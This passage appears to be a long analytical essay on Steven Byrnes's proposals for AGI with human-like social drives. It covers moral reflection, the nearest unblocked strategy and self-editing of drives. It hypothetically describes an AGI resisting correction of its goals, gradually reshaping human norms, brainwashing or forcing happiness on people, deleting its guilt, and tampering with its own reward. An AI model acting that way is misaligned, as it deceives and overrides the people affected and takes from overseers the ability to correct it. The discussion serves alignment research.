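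Acceptance also rose from 29 to 53 percent when Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a different choice because the pill improves how people feel without replacing the world around them. An agent that wanted to make people happier without upsetting them might therefore start with pills.

### How people treat those who can't refuse

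Byrnes mentions lobotomies as a historical case of sympathy overriding people's wishes. The Portuguese neurologist António Egas Moniz introduced the operation in 1935, and American doctors later performed it on roughly 40,000 people. In 1941 Joseph Kennedy arranged one for his 23-year-old daughter Rosemary, whose moods and behaviour had worried the family. The operation left her needing care until she died in 2005.

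Many doctors who performed lobotomies sincerely believed that they were relieving terrible suffering. They also had a practical motive, since hospitals were overcrowded and a lobotomy could make a patient easier to manage. Their profession admired the work enough that Moniz shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1949. In a case like this, Approval Reward would have pushed a doctor in the same direction as sympathy, because Approval Reward protects people's wishes only if those whose approval counts think that wishes should be protected.

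Carers also give people drugs secretly. In a study of Norwegian nursing homes, Øyvind Kirkevold and Knut Engedal (2005) found that staff had hidden drugs in the food or drink of 11 percent of patients in ordinary units and 17 percent in special dementia units within a single week. Some of this was probably justified, because a patient with severe dementia may not understand what she is refusing. But the practice shows that respect for someone's wishes depends partly on how competent they seem. A healthy adult who turned down a lifetime of bliss might seem about as confused to a superhuman agent as that patient seems to a nurse.

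Parents are a more encouraging precedent. They overrule small children many times a day, but rarely to maximise pleasure. They limit sweets, insist on homework and let a child struggle with a puzzle. Parental care clearly has aims besides pleasant feelings, although many of these involve preparing the child for an independent adulthood. An agent that expected people to depend on it forever would have less reason to let them struggle.

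### Reaching the same end by small steps

If the designers succeeded in giving the agent both sympathy and a strong wish to respect social norms, it would refuse to force anyone into a machine. But alignment researchers worry about the "nearest unblocked strategy." When something blocks a capable agent's best route to a goal, the agent tends to take the most similar route still open.

In the *Notes*, Byrnes's pessimist worries that an agent that wanted both to create hedonium and to follow social norms might gradually change the norms until they permitted hedonium, without ever intending to. The pessimist thinks the desire for pleasure would win in the long run because its target is fixed, whereas respect for norms depends on human opinions, which the agent can influence.

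For example, suppose people spend an hour a day in experience machines, and the agent's helpful improvements raise this by 5 percent a year. The first year's increase is three minutes. After 57 years, people would spend about 16 hours a day in the machines (1.05^57 ≈ 16), which is all their waking hours. The agent would never have forced anyone, and each generation might have found its own habits normal.

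The optimist replies that the agent's respect for people needn't be short-sighted. A superhuman agent would notice that its actions were steadily changing human culture, and its desire to treat people well would make it object. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* supports this reply with its account of pride, in which Alex rejects a plan to trick Hugh because he imagines how Hugh would react to the plan itself. Similarly, an agent could imagine describing the whole 57-year plan to people today, most of whom would presumably be appalled.

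However, the reply works only if the agent keeps consulting the people of today. If it updated its imagined judges every year to match current opinion, they might approve of each small step. If it never updated them, it could keep our moral mistakes, as an agent built in 1700 might have gone on defending slavery. This is a version of the earlier dilemma about whether an agent should keep updating its sense of right and wrong. Byrnes leans towards letting values change, as human societies already do, and trusts the agent's foresight to preserve the values most important to it. So the optimist's reply also has to support his answer to this dilemma.

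Pessimists point out that human culture has drifted a long way with barely any forethought. Optimists answer that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single dominant AI could plan ahead. This is a fair distinction, but foresight helps only if the agent looks for such drift and dislikes what it finds. An agent that enjoyed making people happy might have little desire to look, much as people avoid thinking about suffering they don't want to deal with.

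The pessimist also sees an inconsistency in the optimist's argument. Virtue-based desires were supposed to be safe because they concern how the agent acts now, but the optimist also wants them to guard against outcomes decades away. The optimist suggests that the agent could care about the story of its whole life, in which being kind today and guiding people towards a good future are both appealing. The pessimist replies that the two will still sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees that concern for the future will have enough influence when they do. The optimist concedes this and claims only that the plan might work.

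### How strong should each drive be?

The optimist also argues that an overwhelmingly strong Sympathy Reward would make the agent ruthlessly maximise pleasure, while an extremely weak one would have no effect. So there should be a range in between where sympathy influences the agent without overriding everything else.

Whether this range exists depends on how the agent values getting more of what it wants. Suppose it has 100 units of effort to divide between making people feel good and helping them live as they choose. It gives pleasure a weight of 0.6 and choice a weight of 0.4, and it spends *x* units on pleasure. If value rises in direct proportion to effort, then

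*value = 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x) = 40 + 0.2x*

Each unit that the agent moves to pleasure adds 0.2, so it spends all 100 units there. Now suppose that value rises with the logarithm of effort, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before:

*value = 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(100 − x)*

Another unit of effort put into pleasure adds about 0.6/*x* and subtracts about 0.4/(100 − *x*). These amounts are equal when *x* is 60, so the agent divides its effort in proportion to the weights.

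| Weight on pleasure | Weight on choice | Effort on pleasure, linear value | Effort on pleasure, logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 49 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 100 | 51 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 100 | 90 |

With linear value, the optimist's middle range doesn't exist, because a change in the weights from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the agent from ignoring pleasure to pursuing nothing else. With logarithmic value, small errors in the weights have small effects, and both aims always get something. Byrnes similarly uses logarithmic value in *6 reasons* to argue that an agent with two desires could keep dividing its time between them forever.

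Human sympathy may be closer to the logarithmic case, since people's concern grows much more slowly than the number of victims. This could lead an agent to neglect most of humanity. But if engineers corrected it by adding up a separate reaction for each person, the total would grow in proportion to the number of people, and the agent might become more willing to sacrifice everything else for their pleasure.

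The example leaves out a lot. Respecting people's wishes isn't really a project that can have a 40 percent share. An agent that applied the same division to people might put 60 percent of them in machines and leave the rest alone. We want something closer to an objection to every act of force, and even that could fail if the agent expected a large enough gain from using force.

The example also treats people's wishes as fixed. If the agent could make everyone *want* to enter the machine, it could satisfy both aims completely, and diminishing returns would not prevent this. The agent would need a separate objection to manipulating what people want.

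Byrnes concludes that the problem is solvable in principle, contrary to the pessimist's claim, but that getting the balance wrong is a real possibility in practice. Nobody knows the right strength for either drive. He finds some hope in a similar question, how much an AGI should care about the future, because some humans seem to care enough to be useful without trying to seize control. But those humans never had the option of making eight billion people blissful. Even if engineers adjusted the drives until a weak agent behaved well, they wouldn't know whether the same settings would restrain it once it had that option.

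## How do human values change when people reflect on them?

A superhuman agent thinking at 1,000 times human speed could fit a thousand years of moral reflection into its first year. Even if its innate drives stayed the same, its opinions about right and wrong could change enormously. Nobody has watched a mind reflect for that long, so the evidence comes from people who have thought for hours or decades, and from societies whose values have changed over centuries.

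### The hopeful case

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that reasoning tends to widen the moral circle. Altruism began with relatives and neighbours, but people who have to justify their conduct to others need reasons that others can accept, and "because it's good for me" isn't one. Once someone admits that their own interests count no more than their neighbour's, they will struggle to explain why the neighbour's should count more than a foreigner's, or why an animal's pain shouldn't count at all. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that takes people further than they meant to go.

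Thomas Clarkson's life fits this well. In 1785 he entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted the prize and knew little about the slave trade. He won, but on the ride to London he couldn't stop thinking about what he had read about the trade. He sat down by the roadside and decided that somebody had to end it. He spent much of the next 60 years trying.

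Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied to Singer's story in the essay *The Narrowing Circle*. Many earlier peoples cared deeply about dead ancestors, gods and spirits, and most modern Westerners don't. If we discount this change because those beings don't exist or can't feel anything, then part of what looks like moral change is a change in beliefs about which beings exist and can feel.

Eliezer Yudkowsky based a proposal for AI on a similar hope in 2004. Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, a superintelligent AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those predicted wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. The proposal therefore works only if people agree about a good deal after they reflect. A social-instinct AGI would do its own reflecting, so its makers would also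 need it to arrive at values they could accept.

### Moral reasoning as consulting one's reactions

In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes describes moral reasoning using the example of a well-meaning person who sits in an armchair to work out what is right. She finds the thought of a child suffering unpleasant, likes the idea of thinking carefully before she judges, and wonders what her friends would say if they could read her mind. Some of these reactions conflict, so she thinks of further cases until one side wins. Meanwhile, her brain keeps updating both her beliefs and her desires.

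Since these reactions ultimately come from her innate drives, reflection can extend her compassion to people she had never thought about. But she also has innate drives to seek revenge and status, and reflection can extend those too, so this account doesn't imply that thinking longer will make her kinder.

Byrnes's account gives a reason to expect a gap between what people say they value and what they do. Someone who says "I care about animals" is thinking partly about how the listener will take it, so the wish for approval strongly influences the statement. At dinner, the smell of the food has more influence on what they do. Byrnes thinks this happens even when people are completely sincere.

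### Do people who study ethics behave better?

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments across five American states. The gap between the professors' moral views and their reported behavior was clearest for eating meat.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought that regularly eating mammals was bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
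| Had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to object to eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have just eaten one. They were also about as likely as other professors to answer emails that appeared to come from students. Schwitzgebel had earlier found from library records that obscure ethics books, the kind borrowed mainly by professors and advanced students, were about 50 percent more likely to be missing than similar books in other areas of philosophy.

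Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most questions, but this time they reported eating less meat.

These comparisons can't show how reflection changed anyone, because people choose to become ethicists, and some may have chosen the subject because they found it hard to behave well. Still, if decades of careful moral thought usually made people much kinder, surveys like these should have found a larger difference.

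Experiments that teach people moral arguments are a fairer test, and their results are more encouraging. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article and attended a 50-minute discussion, and some also watched a video. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. They also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

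The same team later found a similar drop, from 51 to 42 percent, in new classes, although it had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the lesson. Effects like these can last. Andrew Jalil and colleagues (2023) followed students who had heard one talk about meat's effects on the climate and health. Their meat consumption fell by 5.6 percentage points and hadn't gone back up after three years, though the talk appealed to self-interest as well as morality.

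Arguments can also raise donations. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest to find the philosophical argument that would persuade people to give the most. The people tested had a chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to charity. Those who read the winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Singer, promised an average of $3.98, compared with $2.58 among those who read something unrelated. Because the winner was the best of many entries, this difference probably overstates the effect of a typical argument.

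Moral arguments can evidently change conduct by a modest amount. But in all of these experiments, the researchers chose to present a good argument for kindness, whereas an agent reflecting alone would come across arguments of every kind.

### When reflection makes people cruel

Some people have used moral reasoning to overcome their sympathy. In October 1943, Heinrich Himmler spoke to SS officers in Posen about the murder of the Jews. He complained that every German seemed to know one decent Jew who deserved an exception. He praised his men for staying, in his view, decent after seeing hundreds of corpses lying together.

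The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974) contrasted Himmler with Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery in Mark Twain's novel. Whenever Huck thinks it over, he decides that he is doing wrong and imagines how people at home would despise him. But he feels too much sympathy for Jim to hand him over, whereas Himmler followed his principles despite whatever sympathy he had. In Byrnes's terms, both wanted approval from people with terrible values, and more reflection would have made Huck behave worse.

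Knowing the truth might have changed Himmler's conclusions, since he reasoned from false beliefs about Jews, but correct facts don't rule out every cruel conclusion. Pol Pot and several other leaders of the Khmer Rouge joined Marxist study groups as students in Paris. Roughly 1.5 to 2 million Cambodians died under their government from 1975 to 1979. The leaders were badly wrong about economics, but they also thought a better society justified enormous suffering, and someone with excellent information could think so too.

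Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, thinks researchers shouldn't assume that humans are safe. In two posts from 2018, he compared human values to a machine-learning system, which may work well on familiar inputs and fail badly on strange ones. Even a well-meaning AI could give people new powers faster than they could develop morally. It could also stumble on arguments or pleasures that exploit flaws in human motivation. A social-instinct AGI might have the same flaws, and in a thousand years of thinking it would encounter far more strange ideas than any person has.

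### Would different people agree?

Deliberative polls offer some hope that human social instincts would stay benign in a superhuman agent. Organisers invite a representative group of citizens, give them balanced information and have them discuss it in small moderated groups. In September 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters to Texas for a long weekend. Before the event, 79 percent of the Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States legally. Afterwards, 40 percent did. Democrats became less keen on some ambitious spending plans. A control group of 844 people who weren't invited changed much less.

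David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) got a very different result when they had about 60 people discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, in groups from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

The groups in Colorado had no moderators or balanced briefing materials, and their members mostly agreed from the start. The rules of a discussion can therefore affect whether people converge. This matters for the "Long Reflection", a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. Byrnes worries that the outcome would depend on the rules of debate and that nobody could say which rules were correct.

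He also doubts that people would agree even with unlimited time, because their drives differ in strength. A more compassionate person and a more vengeful one could know every fact about a murderer and still disagree about the punishment.

Even people who started out identical might end up with different values after reflection. Byrnes contrasts moral reflection with mathematics, where the axioms determine what anyone can prove from them. In moral reflection, a person who comes to like a way of thinking, such as trusting simple principles over gut feelings, will judge later questions differently because of it.

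A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people settle each moral problem either by principle or by gut feeling. They begin with one point of trust in each method, and whichever they use gains a point, because it now feels more natural. With *p* points for principle and *g* for gut feeling,

*chance of using principle next = p / (p + g)*

Mathematicians call this Pólya's urn. Over time, the share of trust each person places in principle settles at a value that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 percent. Half of these identical people would end up below 25 percent or above 75 percent, and each might feel that experience had taught them the right balance.

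Suppose that moral problems have correct answers, that principle finds them 70 percent of the time and gut feeling finds the rest, and that people add a point of trust to whichever method was right. Everyone's share of trust in principle would then approach 70 percent. So whether reflection leads people to the same values may depend on whether something outside their own thinking can correct them. Scientists can be corrected by experiments, but if people can check their moral reasoning only against their own reactions, they may diverge more.

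In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (2023), Miya Perry, a psychology researcher and executive coach, rejects the idea that humans have fixed values an AI could discover. She thinks the values people can put into words are products of their culture, their experience and "not a little trauma". She predicts that anyone who believes they fully understand their own values will be surprised by what they do in a new enough environment. Her evidence is mostly ten years of helping clients examine their motives, which can't show how people would change over a much longer time. But it counts against treating the values people state today as a reliable starting point for extrapolation.

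### Which idealised self?

Perhaps people don't need to agree with each other if each could follow the opinions of an idealized version of themselves. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that something is valuable for you if, and because, you would value it after some ideal process of learning and reflection. For example, Denny is about to buy a $10,000 piano, but he would rather donate the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. It seems natural to say that buying the piano would be a mistake by Denny's own standards.

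Carlsmith had found this view attractive, but he came to doubt that it can define the ideal process. The process seems to require full information, and a person who knew everything would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines meeting this version of himself, "galaxy Joe", whose favourite world is full of tiny mirrors bouncing light in complicated patterns. Galaxy Joe says this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something wonderful or gone mad.

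More ordinary cases raise the same problem. Suppose a novel with no factual errors turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Her true values are selfish if her ideal self has read the book and generous otherwise, so somebody has to decide whether the book enlightens people or brainwashes them.

A person deciding how to reflect on her values could choose whichever process she now prefers. But her preferences about how to reflect may conflict with each other, as her other values do, and may be mistaken. She could instead let her ideal self choose, but this is circular because the process determines who her ideal self is, and almost any process can produce a self who approves of it. Someone brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible will be glad of the brainwashing, because they will believe it showed them how important paperclips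 are. For the same reason, an AGI's sincere report that reflection had improved its values would be weak evidence that it had.

One reply Carlsmith considers is that many different ways of reflecting might lead to the same values. Another is that even if they don't, they may agree on enough to be useful. For example, hardly any of his possible selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. A commenter on the essay suggested reflecting in small steps, with each slightly wiser self approving the next. Carlsmith thought this was a reasonable guide in practice, although the commenter admitted that even the early steps involve value judgements.

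Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as advisers. A friend of his was upset to think that his own ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self, since what the friend would want under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to choose how to respond to it.

### When the thing one values disappears

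Reflection can also change values by changing a person's beliefs about the world. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy. But Doggo is really a simple robot with no feelings, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew.

Peter de Blanc (2011) called the general problem an ontological crisis. An ontology is an account of what kinds of things exist, and a crisis occurs when an agent replaces the ontology in which it had defined its goals. Dai's 2012 post gives the example of a robot that collects loose change around a house. Its goals refer to everyday objects such as coins. When a prankster upgrades its picture of the world to particle physics, which contains no coins, the robot crashes.

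Dai argues that people face such crises too. Someone who lived to please God may lose their faith and have to find another purpose. Many people want to survive, but philosophers disagree about what makes a future person the same person as you, and some deny that there is a deep fact about it. People usually carry on and find something to care about, but nobody has a good theory of how they do this or how they should do it.

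For a social-instinct AGI, the most worrying crisis would involve the concept of a person. The AGI might conclude that "suffering" and "wanting" are crude labels for many different processes, just as biologists concluded that there is no single life force. Byrnes expects something like this. He thinks most common-sense intuitions about what is good rest on confused concepts that won't survive a better understanding of the world.

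He sees this as a reason to favour innate social drives over a goal defined in words. If engineers gave an AGI a fixed desire for "human flourishing" and the concept stopped making sense, the AGI might choose a replacement almost at random or stop caring. A person in that position would consider the new situation from many angles and see how they felt about it, and an AGI with human-like social drives could do the same. But an agent that came to see a crying child mainly as a pattern of electrical signals might no longer feel the reaction it needed to consult.

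### Is impartial compassion natural?

A commenter on Byrnes's work argued that our best moral ideas come mostly from culture. For most of history, people kept slaves and saw them suffer every day without objecting. The commenter believed that hardly anyone before the eighteenth century had moral intuitions like those of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible for anyone, however distant. The commenter called these ideas "profoundly unnatural" to our instincts. People first reached them by reasoning, and some have since lived with them long enough to feel them deeply.

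Byrnes thought this was overstated. Effective altruism appeals to compassion, and xenophobia appeals to other innate forces. No movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves, because no human drive responds to that. In his view, even culture depends on innate drives, because people copy those they admire. But he agreed that callous indifference is common, and said that people's drives may not fully determine the values they end up with.

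The historical record supports Byrnes more than the commenter's dates suggest. Mozi taught impartial concern for everyone in China in the fifth century BC. Early Buddhists urged compassion for all living things, and Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop, condemned slavery outright in the fourth century AD. These examples suggest that impartial compassion is not peculiar to modern Europe. But none of these teachers persuaded their society to abolish slavery, so the instinct seems to make it possible for people to arrive at the idea without ensuring that their society adopts it.

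Both may therefore be partly right. Two AGIs with identical compassion could reach opposite views about strangers if one learned from Mozi and the other from Himmler.

### Calling good whatever they come to want

If nobody can predict where reflection will lead, designers could give AGIs social drives that seem good, and then define "good" as whatever those AGIs want after learning and reflecting. Byrnes calls this a "cop-out option". In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he considers a similar plan, though not his favourite, in which an AGI with edited human instincts decides for itself what future to build "while we hope for the best".

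The main argument for the option is that most people are already happy to leave the world to the next generation, even though nobody knows what it will want. Byrnes also relies on his argument from human possibility, which he applies here to moral reflection. And if no moral truth exists apart from such reactions, as Byrnes suspects, there is none for the AGI to miss.

In an exchange with Byrnes, Dai objected that he is happy to trust the next generation only because it can't do anything irreversible. Later generations have so far been able to correct earlier mistakes, but a superhuman agent could make one that lasts forever. Byrnes accepted that the plan would be a single point of failure for the whole future. He defended it only as perhaps the least bad choice, because he doubts that anyone can prevent one AI from becoming dominant.

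Dai also suggested that after careful reflection, AIs might conclude that they should be selfish but cooperate with other powerful agents, which would leave humans with nothing. Byrnes replied that an agent has to want something before it can be selfish, and that friendship and compassion can be among the things it wants. He finds it hard to believe that any amount of thought would make him content with a universe that had neither. Dai was less sure, and finds it plausible that people themselves would eventually choose to stimulate their own pleasure directly, once they were secure and had found no good reason against it.

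Dai argued that if there are moral truths independent of anyone's instincts, an AI's ability to find them and act on them matters more than the drives it starts with. Byrnes's plan would then have the wrong target. Byrnes didn't see how the plan depended on one theory of morality, but the definition clearly does, since it doesn't allow for the AGI to be wrong.

Byrnes also worries about his own option because he suspects that human values have changed over the generations more like a random walk than like progress. He thinks the changes look like progress because we judge the past by our current values. Suppose that values take one step in a random direction each generation. After *n* generations, they will typically have moved about √*n* steps. Our parents' values would be about 1 step from ours, those of 25 generations ago about 5, and those of 100 generations ago about 10. Looking back,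 our ancestors would seem to get steadily closer to the truth, even though each step was random.

Our descendants 100 generations (about 2,500 years) from now would also be about 10 steps away from us. A fast AGI could go through the same amount of change in two and a half years. The widening of the moral circle is some evidence against a purely random walk, which wouldn't keep moving in one direction for long. But people picked that trend as an example after seeing how history turned out, and Branwen's examples show the circle narrowing.

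Byrnes wants both room for moral growth and a future with friendship, play and very little suffering. He fears these wishes conflict, and says he doesn't know which he would choose. Accepting the cop-out definition means giving up the second wish. If an AGI with excellent instincts concluded after long thought that humans should make way for something better, we would have to call that good.

Most people would surely refuse, as Carlsmith's friend could refuse to follow his inner Voldemort. They could treat the AGI's conclusions as advice and reject any that still looked monstrous after a careful explanation. But they could do this only if the AGI waited for their answer, and it might not if it were free to act on whatever it came to want.

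## What would it do to its own drives if it could edit them?

Someone who feels too much guilt can see a therapist, but can't turn down the circuit in the hypothalamus that causes it. A social-instinct AGI might be able to do the equivalent by editing its code. Whether it stayed kind would then depend on whether it wanted to keep the drives that made it kind.

### Gandhi and the murder pill

The standard argument in AI safety is that a capable agent will protect its goals, whatever they are. *Preference stability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want anyone to be murdered and can see that he would murder people after taking it.

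The same reasoning applies to a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips. Suppose it can make 100 a day for ten days. It expects to make 1,000 if it keeps its goal, but only 100 if it accepts an edit after the first day that changes its goal to making cakes. It judges both outcomes by its current goal, so it refuses the edit.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would reason this way. He also doubted that designers could prevent self-editing by making an AI feel sick at the thought of it. If an edit served its goals, the AI would look for a way around the nausea, perhaps by building a second AI to make the edit.

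Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their goals. Two are rather exotic, and one of these involves a goal that refers to its own stored value. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, matters more for social instincts. An agent in a conflict might deter its rivals by adding a desire for revenge, even revenge that would harm the agent itself, and showing them that desire. An AGI built without spite might therefore have a reason to add it.

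Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the standard argument for goal preservation. They think an agent fails by its own standards only if it neglects a goal it still has, so dropping a goal isn't a failure. In an online discussion of their paper, a critic tested this with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. On their view, it isn't irrational for her to leave the button alone, because by the second day she no longer cares about the wall. The critic replied that she makes her mistake earlier, when she still wants a blue wall and chooses not to press the button.

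Much of this dispute is about what it means to have a goal. Let *V₀* be the agent's goal today, *V₁* its goal tomorrow and so on, and let *s₁*, *s₂*, … be the states of the world on each day. An agent could try to maximise either of these totals:

*V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …*

*V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …*

The first agent judges the whole future by today's goal, so it resists any change to that goal. The second judges each day by the goal it will have that day, so, as a commenter in the same discussion pointed out, it would want to give itself goals that were very easy to achieve. Neither agent is much like a person who hopes to become wiser. Southan also accepts that AIs might protect their goals for reasons other than pure instrumental rationality, so even if the paper is right, designers can't assume that an AI will let them correct it.

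*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different objection, that such arguments are about an agent with one overriding goal, whereas evolution gave animals many separate motives. But an agent with several desires can still protect all of them. The earlier agent with logarithmic value, which divided 100 units of effort between people's pleasure and their freedom to choose, would refuse to delete its concern for choice. Without that concern it would spend nothing on choice, which would be infinitely bad by its present standards (ln 0 = −∞). With linear value, the agent already spent nothing on its weaker desire, so it would lose nothing by deleting it.

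### Where wishes about wishes come from

People often want something and wish they didn't, like a dieter who wants candy. They also dislike things they wish they liked, such as homework. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes argues that most theories of rational agents leave little room for such conflicts, because an agent's wishes about its own desires would match those desires. The main effect of wanting something is that you are more likely to get it, so an agent that thinks a cure for cancer would be good will also think it good to want one, and to keep wanting one until the cure exists.

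Approval Reward also influences which desires people want to have. Byrnes says it responds to a person's own thoughts, including thoughts about what they want, even though their friends can't read those thoughts. A desire therefore feels good to have if it would impress the people they admire, and he thinks most of the desires that people call truly their own feel good for this reason.

This gives people little reason to keep a desire fixed. If the people they admire respect someone who can change their mind, they will want to be able to change theirs. They do distinguish growth from brainwashing, but their standard for telling the two apart can also change. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes mentions the cynical explanation that people call themselves older and wiser because they have no choice about changing. An AGI that did have a choice might be less relaxed about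 changing.

Openness to change leaves room for moral growth. As a young lawyer in South Africa, the real Gandhi wrote about black Africans with contempt, and his biographer Ramachandra Guha thinks he later outgrew this. A Gandhi who had locked in all his values at 25 would have refused the murder pill for the rest of his life, but would also have kept his prejudice. An AGI that admired people who admit their mistakes might welcome a correction that a paperclip maximiser would resist.

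The same openness could also let an AGI's values drift. If the people it admired came to respect ruthlessness, it would start wanting to be ruthless. Byrnes expects that an AGI without Approval Reward would change little when it reflected, except to pursue its existing desires more effectively. He expects one with Approval Reward to change as much as people do, or more, because it would have more ways to modify itself. So the drive that designers would add to make an AGI respect people would also make its later values harder to predict.

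### What holds a desire in place

Byrnes notes some exceptions in a footnote. One is a loop in which approval affects what people want to be like, which affects whom they admire and therefore whose approval they want. Someone proud of being honest will tend to admire honest people, and imagining their approval strengthens the pride. Byrnes thinks this can lock desires in, but only mildly.

Preferring companions who already share its desires might do little to stop an agent's desires from changing. Suppose that each year an agent's desires move 10 percent of the remaining way towards those of its companions. They will have moved halfway after about seven years (0.9^6.6 ≈ 0.5). If the agent prefers like-minded companions, the pull might be only half as strong, and the same change would take about 14 years (0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5). But an agent that thought 1,000 times faster than people, and spent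 its time with equally fast AIs, could change that much in about five days.

Another exception is that Approval Reward also produces some consequentialist desires, such as wanting to meet and impress a real person next year. The Gandhi argument applies to these, because an agent that stopped wanting to impress people would probably impress fewer of them.

The same reasoning applies to the main desire that comes from Sympathy Reward, which is for people to feel good. An agent would therefore have a strong reason to protect both this desire, which could lead it to force happiness on people, and its desire for admiration, which could lead it to brainwash them. It would have less reason of this kind to protect the virtue-based desires that were supposed to prevent both outcomes.

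Virtue-based desires have some protection of their own, though. An agent thinking of deleting its honesty has to decide while it is still honest, and the idea would probably disgust it. This should work well against a sudden and obvious deletion, but less well against a series of changes that each seemed reasonable.

### Four edits and what would decide them

An agent that protects its desires may still be willing to rewrite its drives. Byrnes gives the extreme case of an agent that mainly wants reward itself. It would keep that desire but change its reward function to return infinite reward whatever happened.

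An agent that wanted people to be happy wouldn't necessarily value its compassion circuit for its own sake. It would still have a reason to keep the circuit, because a learned desire can fade once reward stops supporting it. But if the agent could also make that desire permanent, it would no longer need the circuit, and removing the circuit would spare it a lot of pain.

Byrnes's account of the drives suggests reasons for and against each possible edit, though he hasn't gone through the edits one by one.

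| Edit | What would favour it | What would oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing guilt | Any desire that guilt gets in the way of | Imagined disapproval, if the people the agent admires value a conscience |
| Dulling painful sympathy | The pain itself | The desire for people not to suffer in future |
| Choosing whom to admire | Disapproval from its present idols | How those idols would feel about the change |
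| Triggering reward directly | Any desire for reward itself | Desires about other people's actual lives |

An agent might keep its **guilt** if it imagined its idols disapproving of the removal. Byrnes says in *Social drives 2* that how people would change themselves with drugs or therapy depends mostly on what their friends and idols admire. But plenty of admirable people think guilt is often excessive, and therapists help patients feel less of it. Sympathy wouldn't reliably protect guilt either. If guilt were the main thing stopping a very compassionate agent from putting people into experience machines, the agent might see its guilt as an obstacle to helping them.

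An agent would be most tempted to dull its sympathy if it felt a great deal of it. Byrnes compares other people's distress to litter in a park. You might pick up one piece, but if there were a dumpster's worth, you would probably go to another part of the park. He was replying to a reader who remembered being overwhelmed by other people's pain as a child and now feels very little of it. The reader thinks the feeling faded partly because it was so exhausting, and is glad to be rid of most of it. Other things in the reader's history might explain the change, and Byrnes wondered why, if this can happen, it seems to happen to so few people. Still, engineers who turn an AGI's compassion up past the human range might give the AGI a stronger reason to turn it down again.

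According to the Gandhi argument, a compassionate agent should hesitate to reduce its own sympathy, because it might then help fewer people. It might compromise by removing the pain of seeing others suffer but keeping the pleasure of seeing them happy, an edit many nurses would probably like to be able to make. In the earlier example of the miserable friend, this edit would remove nearly three-quarters of the immediate incentive to help. Watching her suffer gave the onlooker a reward of −0.58, and helping her until she was fine gave +0.22, so helping improved the reward by 0.80. Without the pain, watching her would give 0, and helping would improve the reward by only 0.22.

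People already have some control over **whom they admire**. Byrnes notes that someone whose friends dislike their interests may drift away from those friends and find new ones who approve. One reader of *6 reasons* went further and deliberately replaced the imagined person whose approval they wanted with a fictional character they had designed. The reader, who had been "pathologically selfless" by their own account, soon began to feel proud of doing things that benefited themselves. They also found that the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them any more, although they still dreaded such deaths in advance. The reader called the result a mess, but not a failure.

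This is only one person's account, and the reader may have been right to want to be less selfless. But the side effect on grief is troubling because the reader had set out to change something else. An AGI that could edit its idols directly might get larger side effects much faster. Its existing idols would offer some protection if, before making the change, it imagined how they would feel about the new ones.

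Whether an agent would **trigger reward directly** depends on what it wants. Omohundro describes a chess-playing robot that keeps a count of its wins. If its goal is to make the count as high as possible, it can stop playing and increase the number, but that would achieve nothing if its goal is to win actual games. An AGI that wanted people to be happy would similarly gain nothing, by its own standards, from a false signal that they were. But it might also have learned from its drives to want the good feeling itself, which would give it a reason to create the false signal.

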